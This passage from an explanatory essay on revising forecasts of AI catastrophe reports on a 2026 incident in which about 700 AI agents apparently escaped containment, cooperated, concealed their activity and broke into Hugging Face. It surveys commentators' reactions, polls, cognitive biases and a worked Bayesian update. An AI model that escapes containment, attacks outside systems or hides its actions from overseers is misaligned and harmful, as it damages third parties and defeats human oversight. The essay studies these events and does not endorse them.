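Anthropic's review is the best evidence that a warning shot can work, because the break-ins it uncovered might have stayed unknown for a long time without the July attack. But finding old incidents doesn't by itself prevent new ones, and the new openness was limited, since Google did not volunteer its own cases.

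Shutting down the prototype removed one dangerous model without restricting what OpenAI builds next. It also ruled out further experiments on the prototype.

The political responses are harder to attribute. More than one company had admitted a break-in by the time the senator's office wrote its letter. California's case relies on a long series of alleged failures, though the attack probably made it easier to bring. If the state wins, the suit could give every laboratory a financial reason to improve its containment, but it would do so by applying existing law, not by adding new rules.

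These responses show that warning shots can change something. They are weak evidence of a lasting reduction in danger, because the clearest effects are a discontinued model and a better record of past incidents. In the earlier formula, q was high but r may be small.

A forecaster who only wants the overall probability of catastrophe doesn't need to know why each safeguard was adopted, because a safeguard that works reduces the danger whatever prompted it. The cause matters for predicting whether the next incident will lead to a similar response. In both cases, the forecaster should leave out improvements that the earlier estimate already included. For example, someone who assumed in June that companies would tighten their tests after a scare should lower the estimate only if the companies have done more than that.

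## How people revised their estimates in practice

Many people wrote that the July attack had changed their minds, but hardly anyone published a numerical estimate from both before and after it. They mostly described which belief had changed. Some revised how soon they expected trouble or how bad they thought it could get. Others were reassured by the lack of damage, lost trust in the laboratories, or became afraid of something they had long accepted in theory.

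### What individuals said had changed

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, is one of the fullest accounts. Its writer works for an AI safety organisation and had put the chance of catastrophe at 5–15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". The post gives no new figure, but the writer still thinks civilisation will probably be here in fifty years, so the new estimate should be below 50%. If the writer started at 10%, for example, the likelihood ratio would be less than 9.

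The writer now thinks that models will ignore rules and ethics once developers remove the outer guardrails. The writer also trusts the companies less, because OpenAI had so little idea of what its agents were doing and the public might never have known if Hugging Face had kept quiet. The writer extends this judgement to the other laboratories, but acknowledges that this is an assumption. The change in timing may matter most. The writer had counted on politicians having five to ten years to react, and now takes seriously the possibility that they have between six months and two years.

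Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Cotra, admitted to a different kind of mistake. Before the August reports, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, had presented takeover scenarios to him as fiction, and Patel found them outlandish. Greenblatt had based some details on real events that he could not yet disclose, and had toned them down. Patel therefore learned about his own judgement as well as about AI. If true stories sound outlandish to him about as often as false ones do, that reaction has a likelihood ratio near 1, and he should stop using it to dismiss scenarios. One case isn't enough to tell how often true stories sound outlandish to him, but it is a good reason for him to check.

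OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the clearest admission by anyone at the company. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, shortly after the attack, he suggested companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do. In mid-August, he wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". This revision concerned severity, specifically the models' capabilities.

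Brockman's claim that OpenAI underestimated its models is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that published tests had already pointed to this level of skill. Both could be right if OpenAI knew its models' test scores but underestimated how well the skill would carry over to real networks. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because Brockman did not say what the earlier estimate was. He was also encouraging security teams to use OpenAI's tools, and underestimating a product's ability is less embarrassing than failing to contain it. In late July, OpenAI reportedly broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and it has not revealed who now signs off on the assessments, so its next estimate may be even harder to check.

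Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* includes exchanges in which people revised their estimates of AI risk both up and down. By Alexander's account, Tyler Cowen took the small amount of damage as a sign that rogue AI might not be so bad. Alexander compared this to taking comfort from the light rain at the edge of a hurricane. His comparison works if we already know the danger will grow, as we do with hurricanes. Someone who doesn't know how severe such incidents tend to be can still learn a little from a mild one.

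Others argued about what the attack meant for trust in OpenAI. Fiora Starlight thought it fitted a pattern of poor training at the company. According to Alexander, the more common view was that the labs were about equally reckless and OpenAI had been unlucky. Beth Barnes of METR credited OpenAI for testing models with their refusals turned down and for not training them to hide bad intentions in their written reasoning. Buck Shlegeris warned against concluding that current alignment training fails, because he suspected that some of the models had never received any. If he is right, the attack is almost no evidence about alignment training.

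The only numerical change in the collection was toward optimism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had estimated the chance of survival under each of several plans for how the world might handle advanced AI. He came to think the better plans were more likely after more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI development. By Alexander's reading, this raised his estimate of the overall chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points. To illustrate with invented numbers, moving 10 points of probability from a plan with a 30% chance of survival to one with a 70% chance adds 0.10 × 40 = 4 points. Kokotajlo was reacting to the letter, so we can't infer from this change what he learned from the attack.

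| Who | What mainly moved | Number given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EA Forum writer | Feeling, trust, timing | 5–15% before, none after |
| Patel | Severity he found believable | None |
| Brockman | Severity (capability) | None |
| Cotra | Severity (scale, cooperation, concealment) | None for the probability of catastrophe |
| Altman | Feeling | None |
| Cowen | Harm | None |
| Kokotajlo | Expected response | Survival up by a single-digit number of points |

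These people chose to write about their reactions, and someone who read the news and kept the same estimate had less reason to post. The list is therefore a poor guide to how much the average informed person revised their estimate.

### Forecasting platforms and panels

Regular forecasters would be a better source, because they record their estimates whether or not anything dramatic happens. But no published comparison seems to isolate the attack's effect on forecasts at Metaculus (a site that combines predictions from volunteers), in the Forecasting Research Institute's panels or in the AI Futures Project's updates. The institute's conditional forecasts date from 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures forecasters had already made a large revision to their dates in April 2026, before the attack and for other reasons.

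The average forecast on a platform can jump after an incident even if nobody revises their estimate. If 100 people forecast an average risk of 10%, and 50 newcomers who average 25% join after the news, the overall average rises to 15%. A fair comparison would track the same people's forecasts on the same question before 16 July, after 21 July and after 26 August.

### Opinion polls before and after July

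Pollsters have more data, but they measure how many people hold a view, not how probable those people think it is. Two American polls repeated a question they had asked within the year before the attack, and neither found an increase in concern. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. That was roughly the same share as in August 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March it was 55%, according to Vesti.bg's *AI не успява да спечели доверието на хората*.

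A third comparison uses two polls taken after the attack. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points, which is larger than the reported rise.

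| Question | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

Some people may have revised their estimates even though these results don't show it. A voter who went from a 20% chance of AI getting out of control to a 60% chance might answer "it could" both times. Estimates could also have risen and then fallen during the long gap between the first two readings.

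Other polls found high levels of worry but have no earlier figures for comparison. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, covers an October poll in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Nobody knows what the hacking figure would have been in June, so the poll can't show whether the attack raised it. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. When asked to choose, even after the summer's news, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

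Worry was also growing before July. Among Americans under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026, according to *Больше половины молодых американцев теперь боятся ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Pew Research Center survey. Higher worry in a September poll might therefore reflect the earlier trend.

Other frightening news also came out in September. One Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of human extinction, another put the probability of extinction within a decade above 10%, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In the September poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about those calls. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That poll was taken between 13 and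 15 September, in the middle of these warnings. Almost one in four Britons said they had cut down on AI or stopped using it, and LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* attributes this to the warnings, not to the attack.

Separating the two causes would have required one poll just before OpenAI's announcement and another before September. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) could serve as the first, since its survey ended on 19 July, but there seems to be no matching survey from August. The polls here also stop in October, so they can't measure any reaction to California's lawsuit in November.

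National averages may hide opposite or unequal reactions. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) offers a possible reason. When its researchers cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, liberals found them fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The research also found that people supported safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so support for regulation doesn't show that people have raised their estimate of the risk.

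### Availability and vividness

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one way a memorable event can distort an estimate. They called it availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death. Participants thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma deaths, which rarely make the news, were about twenty times as common.

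A forecaster asked how often AI agents attack outsiders will think of the 700 agents attacking Hugging Face, and not of the many thousands of test runs in which nothing happened. Writing down the number of runs before estimating is a simple remedy. Availability bias can also make an estimate too low, because unpublicised incidents are as hard to recall as uneventful runs.

It is less clear that vivid details persuade people in themselves. When Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982, they found little evidence that vivid information changed people's judgements more than dull information with the same content. How colourfully the attack was described may therefore have mattered less than how much coverage it got. A dramatic story is not enough reason to dismiss a revision, though, because the agents' cooperation, the most vivid detail in the August reports, was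 also one of the most informative.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Participants were largely unaware of the effect, and in a further experiment they could not undo it when asked to answer as if they didn't know the result.

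The bias affects memory too. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate how likely various events were on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

Remembering a forecast as higher than it was can make a forecaster revise too little. If a forecaster gave the July attack a 10% chance, seeing it happen can multiply the probability of another belief by up to 10. If they misremember the 10% as 30%, they will think the limit is 3.3 and may dismiss evidence that should have changed their estimate more. The same error makes it hard to assess other people's claims that they expected the attack, unless they wrote their expectations down.

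Patel's conversation with Greenblatt is useful for the same reason. He heard some of the details without knowing that they were true, much like Fischhoff's uninformed group, so nobody has to rely on his memory of what he would have believed. Alexander also made a mistake that readers can check. He had publicly guessed that the unreleased model was GPT-6, and *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* withdrew the guess after OpenAI described the model as an internal prototype.

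### Three Mile Island and signal value

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. But Slovic wrote in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that no other accident in American history had been so costly to society. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter and more expensive regulation to the whole industry, and increased opposition to nuclear power.

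Slovic explained this by the accident's signal value, meaning how much people think they can learn from an event about future danger. A train crash can kill many people and have little effect outside the families involved, because people already understand railways. But a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control.

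The July attack had the features of a high-signal event: unfamiliar technology, little visible damage, and operators who did not know what was happening. But the size of the public reaction is weak evidence of how great the danger is, because many people are reacting to the same reports. Signal value is mainly useful for predicting what companies, courts and governments will do next.

### When a shock corrects a belief held only in words

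The EA Forum writer argues that the shock was a correction. The writer had gone along with the arguments for years while feeling that "as nothing like this has ever happened, it never will", and thinks the vivid details of the attack finally removed that feeling. A reader replied that many people had the same conflict between reason and feeling, though METR's report on Anthropic had resolved the reader's own.

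Many voters seem to hold a similar belief in words only. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken about six weeks before the attack. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may have thought they could do nothing about it. Others had probably never acted on their answer or thought much about it.

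Someone like this, who had written 10% but lived as if the risk were 0.1%, can become far more worried and still write 10%. That doesn't justify also raising the estimate to 30% because 10% now feels too low. A higher estimate needs evidence, and fear alone doesn't provide it. The EA Forum writer did name some evidence, including the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's failures, so part of the revision was based on facts. The post doesn't separate that part from the part based on fear, which a written procedure would have helped the writer do.

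### A procedure worked through on the July attack

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster writes down a median date of early 2029 for the first time AI agents get past barriers meant to contain them and break into an outside company. The forecaster also records a 10% chance that such a break-in will be publicly reported by the end of July 2026. For severity, the forecaster estimates a 5% chance that a break-in, if one happens, will involve more than 100 agents.

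After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, the forecaster chooses one estimate to revise, the probability of another such break-in between August 2026 and the end of 2027. The rules exclude connections left open by mistake and count cases by the date they happened. These rules later exclude the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, but those cases are still evidence about how agents behave.

**Assigning likelihoods.** The forecaster considers three explanations. In the first, the attack depended on an unusual test and model. In the other two, agents commonly attempt such things, and companies either usually catch them or often miss them. The table shows the invented inputs and the results.

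| | Before | Chance of another break-in | Chance of the July report | After July | Chance of the August findings | After August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual test | 50% | 10% | 5% | 26% | 30% | 22% |
| Common, usually caught | 30% | 20% | 10% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| Common, often missed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 42% | 60% | 70% |
| **Overall chance of another break-in** | **23%** | | | **34%** | | **46%** |

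The average chance of the July report, weighted by the "before" column, is 9.5%, close to the 10% in the January notes. If the average had been 40%, hindsight would have been a likely cause of the difference.

**Revising provisionally.** The July report raises the estimate from 23% to 34%. By the end of July, OpenAI had announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour and that it would publish its own technical report. The forecaster can therefore decide in advance how to respond to the results. If the reports show that OpenAI missed warnings and took days to recognise its own agents, the estimate will rise to 46%. If they show that it didn't, the estimate will fall to 28%. The forecaster thinks the bad finding has a 36% chance, so the weighted average of the two revised estimates is 34%, which matches the current estimate.

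When the forecaster revisits the estimate in August, the reports contain the bad finding, so the estimate becomes 46%. The reports also reveal that about 700 agents took part, which was very unlikely according to the January notes. This severity is a large surprise, but if it is about equally improbable under all three explanations, it should change a separate estimate of how many agents the next attack will involve, not this one. The forecaster treats the low level of damage in the same way. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size at least was not unusual, and the forecaster might adjust the inputs to reflect that. The 46% remains provisional, since Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

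After 2027, the forecaster can score each estimate by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, counting a break-in as 1 and no break-in as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Estimate | Score if there is another break-in | Score if there is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% (before) | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 34% (after July) | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 46% (after August) | 0.29 | 0.21 |

One result can't show whether the revisions were sensible, since a good revision will sometimes score worse than no revision. After twenty or thirty such questions, the forecaster can see whether their estimates usually improve after an incident or overshoot. If they also record the reason for each revision and, separately, how frightened they felt, they can check later whether their largest errors came when they were most afraid.
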